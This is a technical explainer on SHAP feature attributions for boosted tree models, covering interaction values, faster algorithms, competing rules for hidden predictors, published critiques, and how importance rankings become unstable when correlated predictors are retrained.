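A SHAP value combines what a predictor does by itself with its share of every interaction. SHAP interaction values separate the two. For a pair of predictors $i$ and $j$, the starting point is the change from revealing both predictors minus the changes from revealing each one alone:

$$\nabla_{ij}(S) = \big[f_x(S{+}i{+}j) - f_x(S)\big] - \big[f_x(S{+}i) - f_x(S)\big] - \big[f_x(S{+}j) - f_x(S)\big].$$

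Here $S$ is a set of other predictors that are already known, and $S{+}i$ is the same set with $i$ added. The interaction value is a weighted average of this quantity over all such sets, divided by two:

$$\Phi_{i,j} = \frac12 \sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(M-2-s)!}{(M-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(S),$$

where $s$ is the number of predictors in $S$. The factor of ½ gives each predictor half of the interaction. What remains of the SHAP value is the main effect, $\Phi_{i,i} = \phi_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\Phi_{i,j}$.

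For tree B on the day with wet soil and heavy rain, $\nabla$ is 65 − 20 − 25 = 20, so each predictor gets 10 from the interaction.

| | Soil | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| **Soil** | 20 | 10 |
| **Rain** | 10 | 25 |

The rows add up to the SHAP values of 30 and 35, and the whole table adds up to 65. Tree A's table is the same except that rain's main effect is 20 instead of 25. The interaction values therefore show exactly where the trees differ, since their predictions differ by an amount that depends only on rain.

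A predictor can also have a SHAP value without any main effect. The documentation of the SHAP Python package gives an example of one XGBoost tree trained on a target equal to $2a - 3b + 2bc$, where each predictor is close to either −0.5 or 0.5. In a row where all three are 0.5, the main effects are 1 for $a$, −1.5 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The interaction between $b$ and $c$ adds 0.5, and $c$ receives half of it, so its SHAP value is 0.25. Soil type in a crop model could behave like $c$ if it mattered only in combination with rainfall.

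The program calculates the interaction value of $i$ and $j$ from the difference between the SHAP values of $i$ with $j$ known and with $j$ hidden. It therefore has to repeat the Tree SHAP calculation for each predictor, which raises the running time to $O(TMLD^2)$.

### Faster algorithms

Later algorithms compute the same default SHAP values in less time. Fast TreeSHAP v2 does part of the work once per tree, before processing any rows, but the computation this requires grows exponentially with depth. Linear TreeSHAP reduces the running time to $O(TLD)$ by using the polynomials more efficiently, but it can accumulate rounding errors. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that the sum of Linear TreeSHAP's values was off by less than a trillionth with 10 leaves, by about 10 with 10,000 leaves, and by about 700 with 100,000. Boosted trees usually have a few dozen leaves at most, so the error would matter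 mainly for very deep trees.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) replaces the average over orders with an average over probabilities. If each of the other predictors is known with probability $p$, the expected credit for predictor $i$ depends on $p$, and its average over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 is exactly the SHAP value. In tree A, on the day with both conditions, rain's credit is 20 if soil is hidden and 40 if it is known, so its expected credit is $20 + 20p$, which averages 30.

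For a tree, this expected credit is always a polynomial in $p$, so a standard method of numerical integration can average it exactly from its values at a few chosen points. Eight points are enough for any path with up to 16 different predictors. In the experiments, eight points also reduced the error to the rounding level of single-precision numbers on much deeper trees, whereas the original algorithm became unstable beyond a depth of 32.

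On 12 XGBoost models, the new algorithm was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on an ordinary processor, and 3.8 to 58 times as fast for pairwise interactions. The speedup matters mostly for big models. With a small California housing model, both algorithms took about 0.003 seconds to explain 1,000 rows. With a model of 1,000 trees and about 3,700 leaves per tree, Tree SHAP took 29 seconds and the new algorithm took 7.7.

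XGBoost switched to this algorithm in June 2026 to improve numerical stability and speed, according to *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)* (2026). The shap package uses XGBoost's own code to compute the default SHAP values for XGBoost models, so its users also get the new algorithm when they update XGBoost. For a model of ordinary depth, the old and new values should differ only by rounding error.

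## What SHAP values guarantee and what they depend on

SHAP values are usually recommended because they have proven properties, while gain and split counts can rank predictors wrongly even in a tree with two splits. The proofs start from $f_x(S)$, the expected prediction when only the predictors in the set $S$ are known. A trained model makes predictions for whole rows, so computing $f_x(S)$ requires choosing how to fill in the unknown predictors. Different choices can give different SHAP values for the same prediction.

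### Three properties and what they cover

Lundberg and colleagues name three properties. Local accuracy means that a row's credits and the average prediction add up to the model's prediction for that row. Missingness means that a predictor without a value gets no credit. Consistency, which gain and split count lack, has this form for a model that changes from $f$ to $f'$:

$$f'_x(S{+}i) - f'_x(S) \ge f_x(S{+}i) - f_x(S)\ \text{ for every } S \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi'_i \ge \phi_i.$$

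For a given $f_x$, Shapley's formula is the only way of dividing the credit that has all three properties. Each way of filling in hidden predictors has its own unique set of SHAP values, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them. The properties also apply to a single trained model, so they do not limit how much the values may change when the analyst retrains it.

Game theorists usually derive the formula from a different list of properties. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) list them in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*: symmetry (two players who always contribute the same get the same credit), the dummy rule (a player who never contributes gets nothing) and additivity (the credits for the sum of two games are the sums of the credits). Additivity lets Tree SHAP handle each tree separately, but Kumar and colleagues argue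 that it has little justification when predictors interact strongly. Suppose a crop model multiplies the rainfall anomaly by the temperature anomaly, and the two are independent and average zero. On a day when rainfall is 30 mm above average and temperature is 0.1 degrees above average, the output is 3, and each predictor gets 1.5. The credits are always equal, however extreme one anomaly is. The equal split is defensible because neither anomaly has any expected effect until the other is known, but it doesn't show which one was unusual.

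### Three rules for a hidden predictor

The interventional rule (also called marginal) keeps the known values and takes the hidden ones from the rows of a background dataset, whatever the known values are. For $n$ background rows $\tilde x$,

$$f_x(S) = \frac1n \sum_{\tilde x} f(x_S, \tilde x_{-S}),$$

where $x_S$ are the known values and $\tilde x_{-S}$ the borrowed ones. The conditional rule averages only over cases that agree with the known values, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$. The path-dependent rule is the default one in Tree SHAP, which weights the branches by the tree's own row counts.

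*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the rules produce different results. Two rain gauges each record "yes" or "no". They always agree, and each records "yes" on half of the days. The model outputs 1 if the first gauge records "yes" and 0 otherwise, and it never uses the second. On a day when both record "yes", the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½.

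| Rule | Only gauge 1 known | Only gauge 2 known | Credit for gauge 1 | Credit for gauge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Path-dependent | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Under the conditional rule, a "yes" from gauge 2 implies a "yes" from gauge 1, so it raises the expected prediction to 1. Whichever gauge comes first gets a credit of ½, and the other gets 0. The path-dependent rule cannot credit gauge 2, because the tree never splits on it and so has no information about it. Lundberg and colleagues introduced the branch counts as an estimate of the conditional expectation. Kumar and colleagues classify Tree SHAP as a conditional method but note this exception.

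### Two trees with the same predictions

The path-dependent rule also differs from the interventional rule. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed two trees that make identical predictions but get different path-dependent values. The trees' predictors are abstract, so the table uses the paper's numbers in an invented crop model in which farmers irrigate mostly in dry years.

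| Season | Irrigated | Share of rows | Predicted yield (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Yes | 33% | 2.03 |
| Wet | Yes | 1% | 2.03 |
| Dry | No | 27% | 1 |
| Wet | No | 39% | 2 |

One tree splits on irrigation, then splits the unirrigated plots by season. The other splits on season, then on irrigation. After the first split, the squared error per row is 0.160 in one tree and 0.158 in the other, so a slightly different sample of plots could produce either tree. For an unirrigated plot in a dry year, the prediction is 1, which is 0.74 below the average. The rules divide this shortfall as follows.

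| Rule | Dry season | No irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, irrigation split first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, season split first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | −0.382 | −0.358 |

If the season is hidden, the irrigation-first tree has already sent the plot to the unirrigated branch, so it averages dry and wet years in the ratio 27 to 39, as the conditional rule does. If irrigation is hidden, the tree averages its two main branches in the ratio 34 to 66, the ratio in the whole table, as the interventional rule does. The season-first tree follows the interventional rule when the season is hidden and the conditional rule when irrigation is hidden. The path-dependent values therefore mix the two rules, and the order of the splits determines the mixture.

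This also limits the consistency guarantee. The two trees' predictions respond to the season in the same way, yet the season's credit falls from 0.490 to 0.287 when one tree replaces the other. The theorem still holds because it is about $f_x(S)$, which differs between the trees. But most users care about whether equal responses get equal credit, and this kind of consistency fails for the default Tree SHAP values when predictors are correlated. When the predictors are independent, the three rules give the same values and the problem disappears.

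As with gain, averaging over many trees probably reduces the difference, but Filom and colleagues show that the path-dependent values do not approach either of the other two, however large the dataset is.

Analysts can choose interventional values in the shap package with the `feature_perturbation` setting. The running time then grows in proportion to the number of background rows. The package's documentation recommended between 100 and 1,000 rows, according to Filom and colleagues. A small background set gives noisy values, because the squared error of the estimate shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of rows. Filom and colleagues found a way to avoid this tradeoff for CatBoost models. CatBoost trees repeat one test across each level, so the row counts in the leaves already contain all the probabilities that the interventional rule needs. Their algorithm calculates the values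 for every leaf once, from the whole training set, and then looks them up for each new row.

### The argument over the right rule

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional rule on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, however rainfall, soil and rivers are related in the world. To find what an input contributed, they ask what happens to the output when someone sets that input and the others keep their usual distribution. The expected output is then the interventional average. This rule gives no credit to an input that the model ignores, whereas the conditional rule gave gauge 2 a credit of ¼. Janzing and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to try to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

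Like plain shuffling, the interventional rule has the weakness of evaluating the model on rows that cannot occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a table in which one column is the product of two others. Filling in that column from another row nearly always breaks the product, and the model has learned nothing about such rows. They also cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real rows but behave differently on the artificial rows an explainer creates, so the explanation hides the discrimination. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland therefore favor the conditional rule for uses such as risk management. Another argument for the conditional rule is that a predictor can be informative even if the formula does not use it. If a forecaster wants to know which readings indicate a high forecast, gauge 2 is as good as gauge 1, so the two should get equal credit.

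With $d$ predictors, the conditional rule requires the analyst to estimate up to $2^d$ conditional distributions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates them with large models pretrained on many tables. The values also depend on which columns the analyst includes, as Kumar and colleagues prove. In flood-risk tree A, wet soil and heavy rain each had a credit of 30. If the analyst adds an exact copy of the rain column, the conditional rule gives wet soil 33.3 and each rain column 13.3. Rain's total falls from 30 to 26.7, although the predictions are unchanged.

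Researchers still disagree about which rule is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) finds that the marginal version now dominates recent work and the most common software. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional rule for debugging a model and the conditional rule for describing what the observed data predict. Intermediate proposals include interventional averages restricted to plausible rows, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a rule based on known causal relations. For a flood model with strongly correlated weather columns, the choice of rule can matter more than the choice between two boosting programs, so SHAP values are hard to interpret if their source does not name the rule.

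### Credit for a predictor unrelated to the target

Both the interventional and conditional rules can give credit to a variable that carries no information about the target by itself. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) examines such variables, called suppressors, which help a model remove error from another predictor. Suppose a sensor's reading is the true soil moisture plus an error that depends on temperature, and temperature is unrelated to moisture. The best model subtracts the error. On a day of average moisture, when heat adds 2 points to the reading, it correctly predicts average moisture. The interventional credits are +2 for the reading and −2 for temperature. If moisture and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, the conditional credits are +0.5 and −0.5.

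An analyst might conclude from these values that hot days are dry days, which is false in this example. The credit given to temperature is accurate as a measure of reliance, since the model uses temperature and would predict worse without it, but it is misleading as a sign of association with the target. Simpler models have the same problem, because a linear model would also give temperature a nonzero coefficient for the same reason. Haufe and colleagues conclude that explanation methods "do not address well-defined problems" and so cannot reliably support scientific discovery.

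### What the values reveal about small changes

Rainfall can have a positive SHAP value even when more rain would lower the prediction, although many readers take a positive value to mean that more rain would raise it. Kumar and colleagues give a one-predictor example, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 1$ the prediction is at its maximum of 2, the average prediction is 0, and the SHAP value is 2. Similarly, temperature would have its largest possible SHAP value for a crop at its ideal temperature, even though any change in temperature would lower the predicted yield.

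Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of example into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose someone has to use only a predictor's score for one row to decide between two descriptions of the model near that row, such as "the output rises with rainfall" and "the output falls with rainfall". The test's sensitivity is how often it detects the second description when it is true, and its specificity is how often it keeps the first when that is true. Random guessing gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1, and the theorem states that no test based on the score can guarantee a higher total across all the models considered.

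The theorem applies to any score that is complete, meaning locally accurate, and linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each predictor's score depends only on its own term. Interventional SHAP values satisfy both conditions, but conditional values can violate linearity when predictors are correlated, as the credit for gauge 2 shows. The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include functions that behave in any specified way near the row and are piecewise linear elsewhere. For any score value and any local behavior, some model in such a class has both.

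Neural networks meet this condition, but boosted trees do not, because their outputs change in steps. The same construction still works with steps. Suppose two boosted models use only rainfall, have an average prediction of 30, and predict 40 for a day with 25 mm. Above 26 mm, one predicts 60 and the other 20. Rainfall has a SHAP value of 10 for that day in both models, so the value does not indicate how the prediction would change with another 2 mm.

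Because a worst-case result does not show how often the inference fails in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied specific cases. For the simple family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and the background values in a certain range, the sign of the score at $x = 1$ contradicts the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing at choosing the direction of change that raises the output and at detecting whether the output responds to a predictor at all. On the simpler tabular datasets, methods that look only at the neighborhood of the row sometimes did better. They tested no tree models, so how often such errors occur in boosted models remains an open question.

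Their remedy is to query the model directly. To find out whether more rain would raise a flood forecast, an analyst can rerun the prediction with 20 nearby rainfall values, keeping the rest of the row fixed. With a boosted model this takes a fraction of a second. It shows exactly how the model's forecast responds to rainfall, as long as the changes are small enough that the altered rows remain plausible.

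### Irrelevant predictors with higher scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise a different objection, starting with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a predictor relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of predictors whose values guarantee that prediction. They construct classifiers in which a relevant predictor has a SHAP value of zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero value.

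*Explainability is Not a Game* describes a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. The tree always predicts 1 for honors students, while its prediction for other students depends on their household and field of study. For an honors student from an urban household who studies science, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives SHAP values of 0 for honors status, 0.08 for household and −0.5 for field, even though changing the household or field would not change this student's prediction.

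A regression example from the same group, adapted here to a farm, shows how this happens. An irrigated plot earns a profit of 1 in any season. An unirrigated one earns $1 - 6\alpha$ in a dry season and $1 + 2\alpha$ in a wet one. All four cases are equally common, so the average is $1 - \alpha$. For an irrigated plot in a wet season, irrigation is credited with $+\alpha$ if it is added first and $-\alpha$ if it is added after the season. Its SHAP value is therefore 0, and the wet season gets all of the credit, $\alpha$. The season's score grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases, although the profit on irrigated plots stays at 1.

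The examples assume that all predictors are independent and that every combination is equally likely. Under that assumption the three rules for hidden predictors agree, so choosing another rule would not prevent the reversals. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals exist for yes/no functions of any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the failures to continuous functions with limited slopes. The problem therefore does not depend on the size or roughness of the model. The proofs do not establish how many models trained in practice are affected, which *A Refutation* leaves to future research.

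Much of the dispute is about which question SHAP values answer. A SHAP value is relative to the average prediction, so most of the credit in the farm example comes from the season's effect on other plots. The objection is therefore strongest against a common interpretation, which is that a score of zero means the feature did not matter for that prediction. Létoffé and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP.

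### Repairs and their limits

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, blame the choice of $f_x$ and keep Shapley's formula. They replace the expected prediction with a yes/no value:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the predictors in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On the irrigated plot, fixing irrigation guarantees the profit and fixing the season does not, so irrigation gets a score of 1 and the season gets 0. In general, a predictor now has a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so they cannot show whether a predictor raised or lowered a forecast.

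*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that computing the new scores is NP-hard even for some restricted kinds of classifier, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The group's program, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling and, for complex models, checks the guarantee only against a sample of rows. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), with most weight on the top three predictors. On the three datasets with XGBoost models, the average overlap was between 0.05 and 0.43. They report essentially no correlation between the two methods, although the overlap reached 0.84 for a decision tree on a small flower dataset. The SHAP values for the XGBoost models came from a sampling method instead of Tree SHAP, so sampling error may explain part of the gap. A low overlap also does not show which ranking is better, because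 the two scores measure different things.

The repair also needs tolerances for environmental data. A flow forecast almost never stays exactly the same when other inputs change, so the analyst has to decide how close counts as the same prediction, perhaps within 5 m³/s. Rainfall and temperature need a similar tolerance. Otherwise, the only sample row with exactly the same rainfall might be the one being explained, and rainfall alone would appear to guarantee the forecast. *The Explanation Game* allows for both kinds of tolerance but leaves their sizes to the user.

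Other researchers keep the expected prediction but change how it treats dependent predictors. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) replaces conditional averages with a different projection that accounts for the dependence, and reports credits that follow the formula of a small test model more closely. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring predictors separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated predictors, and proposes scoring groups instead. For two rain gauges that always agree, a group score avoids having to divide the credit between them, and the interventional and conditional rules both give the pair ½.

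## Correlated predictors and rankings that change on retraining

Each score discussed so far describes one fitted model. Retraining the model with a new random seed may hardly change its predictions but still swap the positions of two rain gauges in the importance ranking. Stability is the extent to which a ranking stays the same after such retraining, and correlated predictors can reduce it sharply.

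### Measuring stability

The most common measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It covers the whole list, but most readers look only at the top. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists called the set of top features the most critical information they use. Krishna and colleagues therefore also measured the share of top predictors that two rankings have in common, the share in the same position, and the share of pairs in the same order. If two top-five lists contain the same predictors but swap first and second place, they share 100% of their members, 60% of their positions and 90% of their pairwise orders. Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on one model, but the same measures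 work for one method on retrained models. For random forests, *Local MDI+* (2025) counts how many different predictors enter a row's top list over five refits.

Which model has the most stable importance rankings can depend on how stability is measured. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares SHAP rankings of 47 predictors over 190 pairs of random seeds. By Spearman correlation, a linear model was the most stable at 0.92, while gradient boosting and a random forest reached 0.76 to 0.79 because their many near-zero scores changed order at random. For the top five predictors, the two tree models were the most stable, with an overlap (shared predictors divided by all predictors on either list) of 0.80 for boosting and 0.76 for the forest, against 0.38 for a neural network.

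### How boosting can concentrate credit

Suppose two rain gauges carry nearly the same signal and are equally useful for predicting a river's flow. Their gains differ so little that the random sample of rows can decide which one the first tree splits on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this choice affects all later trees. In their account, after a first split on gauge 1, both gauges have less left to explain, but gauge 1 still has a slightly higher gain on the residuals. The next tree is then more likely to split on gauge 1 again, and over hundreds of trees this chance lead grows into a large difference in credited importance.

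They illustrate the effect with a simplified form of boosting that fits a straight line on one predictor at a time. Predictors $A$ and $B$ have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and the target is $A$ plus noise. After a first step on $A$ with learning rate $\nu$, the residual is $(1-\nu)A$ plus noise. The possible gain from the next step is $(1-\nu)^2$ with $A$ and $\rho^2(1-\nu)^2$ with $B$. The gain with $A$ is therefore $1/\rho^2$ times the gain with $B$, or about 1.23 times when $\rho = 0.9$.

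Here, however, $A$'s advantage is justified, because $A$ alone drives the target. If both predictors contribute equally, each starts with the same covariance $c$ with the target. A step on $A$ reduces that covariance to $c(1-\nu)$ for $A$ but only to $c(1-\nu\rho)$ for $B$. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, $A$ keeps 81% of its original gain and $B$ keeps 83%, so the next step uses $B$. The steps then alternate between the two predictors and the credit stays balanced, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix.

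They attribute the concentration in real boosted trees to three things that the straight-line version lacks. Trees split at thresholds, so the gains alternate less neatly. In deeper trees, the top split affects which predictors are useful further down. Column sampling sometimes hides one of the two predictors, which can give the other a run of early splits.

To test the idea, they simulated five equally important predictors with a correlation of 0.9 and measured the share of the group's credit that went to its top member. That share rose steadily as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged independent models with the same total number of trees. The experiment supports the claim that long sequences of trees concentrate credit. It is weaker evidence that the residuals are the cause, because averaging would also cancel arbitrary choices that arose in some other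 way.

### One model against an average of many

The main experiment used 5,000 rows and 50 predictors in ten groups of five. The target was a weighted sum of the group averages, with weights from 2.0 down to 0, plus noise. Caraker and colleagues generated new data 50 times at each level of correlation within the groups, ranked the predictors by mean absolute SHAP value, and averaged the Spearman correlation between rankings over all pairs of runs.

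They compared four ways of producing the ranking with XGBoost. The first, which is the usual one, explains the best of 30 tuned models. The second explains a single model with about 15,000 trees. The third averages the SHAP values of 30 models that differ only in their random seed. The fourth is their own method, DASH, which trains 200 models with random settings, discards those that predict poorly, picks up to 30 that use the columns differently from one another, and averages their SHAP values.

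| Correlation within groups | Best tuned model | One very long model | Average over new seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

Both averages remained as stable as before when the correlation rose, while the single models became less stable. Plain retraining with new seeds did as well as DASH, so an analyst who only wants a stable ranking does not need the more elaborate method.

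Some of the very long model's instability probably comes from a poor fit, although Caraker and colleagues treat its poor result as strong evidence for their mechanism. The long model was already 0.017 behind the tuned one when the predictors were uncorrelated, almost as much as the 0.020 at a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, its typical error was also higher, at 0.73 against 0.61, where the noise alone accounts for 0.5. The tuned model's decline from 0.974 to 0.952 is cleaner evidence that correlation matters.

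All of these numbers are close to 1, but the measure is not very sensitive here. If the ten groups were always in the right order and the five predictors inside each group were in random order, the expected Spearman correlation would still be 0.99. The overlap of the top five predictors differs much more between methods at a predictor correlation of 0.9. It was 0.92 for the average over new seeds and 0.86 for DASH, but only about 0.55 for the tuned model and 0.43 for the long one. The five strongest predictors all belong to one group. If a model gives most of that group's credit to two or three of them, predictors from the next group can move into the top five.

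To separate the sources of variation, Caraker and colleagues combined seven datasets with seven model seeds at a correlation of 0.9. For the tuned model, the choice of model accounted for 40.6% of the variation in importance scores, the data sample for 37.6%, and interaction and noise for the remaining 21.8%. With DASH, total variation fell by about two thirds, the model's share fell to 16.2%, and the data's share rose to 73.6%. Averaging over models removes most of the variation caused by the arbitrary choice of model, but much less of the uncertainty from having only one sample of data.

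The paper also reports an "accuracy" score, which compares each ranking with a true ranking that gives all members of a group equal importance. The averaged methods score well partly because they tend to divide credit evenly whether or not the predictors are equally important. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the opposite case, in which one predictor drives the target and a second is only correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.9, the second predictor received 6.8% of the credit from the tuned model, 7.4% from the average over new seeds and 8.9% from DASH. At 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

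When the target included nonlinear effects and interactions, every method became less stable, and DASH gained an advantage. At a correlation of 0.9 it scored 0.887, against 0.857 for the average over new seeds and 0.811 for the tuned model. The researchers suggest that models with varied settings and column samples cover more of the ways to represent an interaction.

They also retrained models on three real tables, keeping the rows fixed so that only the models varied.

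| Data | Predictors | Best tuned model | Average over new seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumors | 30 | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 81 | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 8 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The tumor table has 21 pairs of predictors with correlations above 0.9, because radius, perimeter and area all measure size. On this table, choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 made the ranking less stable, lowering the stability score from 0.376 to 0.339. This is probably because many settings predict about equally well, so the best one changes from run to run.

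### Many good models, many rankings

Fisher and colleagues took an older approach that avoids retraining. They consider all models of a chosen type whose error is within a small margin of the best, and calculate the lowest and highest reliance on a predictor among them. They call this range model class reliance. If even the lowest value is high, every model in this group relies heavily on the predictor. A wide range means that models can fit the data about equally well while relying on the predictor to very different degrees.

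The two-gauge river from the discussion of permutation shows how much a predictor's importance can vary among models with nearly equal error. A model that gives gauge 1 a weight of $w$ and gauge 2 a weight of $1-w$ has a squared error of $20 + w^2 + (1-w)^2$, which is lowest, at 20.5, when the weights are equal. If the analyst accepts any error up to 2% above that, $w$ can be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. Gauge 1's permutation score, $200w^2$, can then range from 0.4 to 182 while soil moisture always scores 10, so gauge 1 could rank first or last.

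Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin extended the idea in 2020 by plotting the importance of several predictors together for the whole set of good models, which they called a cloud. The cloud can show that a good model may ignore either gauge but not both. The set also includes models that a boosting program would never produce, so the ranges of importance can be much wider than the variation an analyst sees on retraining.

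### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and his co-authors turned this ambiguity into a theorem in a second paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026). It concerns three properties of a ranking:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places $A$ above $B$ whenever the model's score for $A$ is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
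- It is complete if it puts every pair in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that, for any two predictors $A$ and $B$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores $A$ higher and another that scores $B$ higher. A complete ranking has to choose an order, say $A$ above $B$. If the ranking is stable, the same order applies to both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model would have to place $B$ above $A$, so no ranking can be complete, stable, and faithful.

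Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. The core result requires only the assumption about the two models. The full project contains 305 theorems based on 16 axioms, and formalizing it exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption that retraining can reverse the order of two predictors. In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues call it a one-line observation that a constant ranking cannot agree with models that disagree with each other. How far the theorem applies to a particular flood model therefore depends on whether retraining reverses the order of its predictors. They show that it must if the two predictors are interchangeable in the process that generates the data and the training procedure is random and treats all columns alike. Each order then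 has a probability of one half, so any fixed order disagrees with half of the models.

Real predictors are seldom exactly interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make their rankings unstable. In 50 models of the tumor data, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Average area and average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order flipped in 2% of comparisons. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, the rankings of three correlated pairs never became unstable because one member of each pair was much more important.

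The paper's results are inconsistent about how much the coefficients must differ to prevent ranking flips. With a correlation of 0.9 and average coefficients of 1, one experiment still found flips in 40% of comparisons when the coefficients differed by 0.5. A second experiment found none once they differed by 0.2.

Retraining also needs a source of randomness. Without sampling of rows or columns, XGBoost gave the same ranking for all 50 seeds. The code Caraker and colleagues give for averaging 25 models changes only the seed, and XGBoost samples neither rows nor columns by default, so the code would produce 25 identical models and an apparently perfect stability score. An analyst has to turn on sampling or train on different subsets of the data. When the researchers fixed the seed and trained each model on a newly drawn 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of tumor predictors were unstable, compared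 with 67 when XGBoost did the sampling.

### How uneven the credit becomes

The theorem does not say how much more credit the favored predictor gets. For that, Caraker and colleagues add assumptions about boosting. A predictor's importance is proportional to its number of splits. In a model with $T$ trees, the predictor chosen first gets $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits, and each correlated neighbor gets $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. The ratio between them is

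$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

which is about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 10.3 at 0.95.

The factor $1-\rho^2$ is the share of the neighbor's variance that the first predictor cannot explain. The argument compares this remainder with the first predictor's whole signal, as if the trees had removed the shared signal from one predictor and left it intact in the other. Lean verifies that the ratio follows from the split counts, but whether boosted trees behave this way has to be tested empirically.

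They do so only roughly. A tree with one split can capture at most $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed predictor. The researchers therefore corrected the ratio to $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of variance the tree captures. An $\alpha$ of 0.60 gave a good fit for one-split trees. The table compares the measured ratios of split counts with the uncorrected formula.

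| Trees | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Uncorrected formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula overstates the imbalance by a factor of two to four. For trees of depth 10, the ratio was already 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3, so most of their imbalance has some other cause. SHAP values were not closely proportional to split counts either, since the ratio of the two typically varied by 35% between predictors in one-split trees and by 66% at depth 6. The formula is best used as a warning that the imbalance can grow with correlation, and should not be used to correct a published score.

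### How common the problem is

To measure how often rankings flip, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, most of them from a standard benchmark collection. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of predictors with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 predictors and 93% of those with 20 or more.

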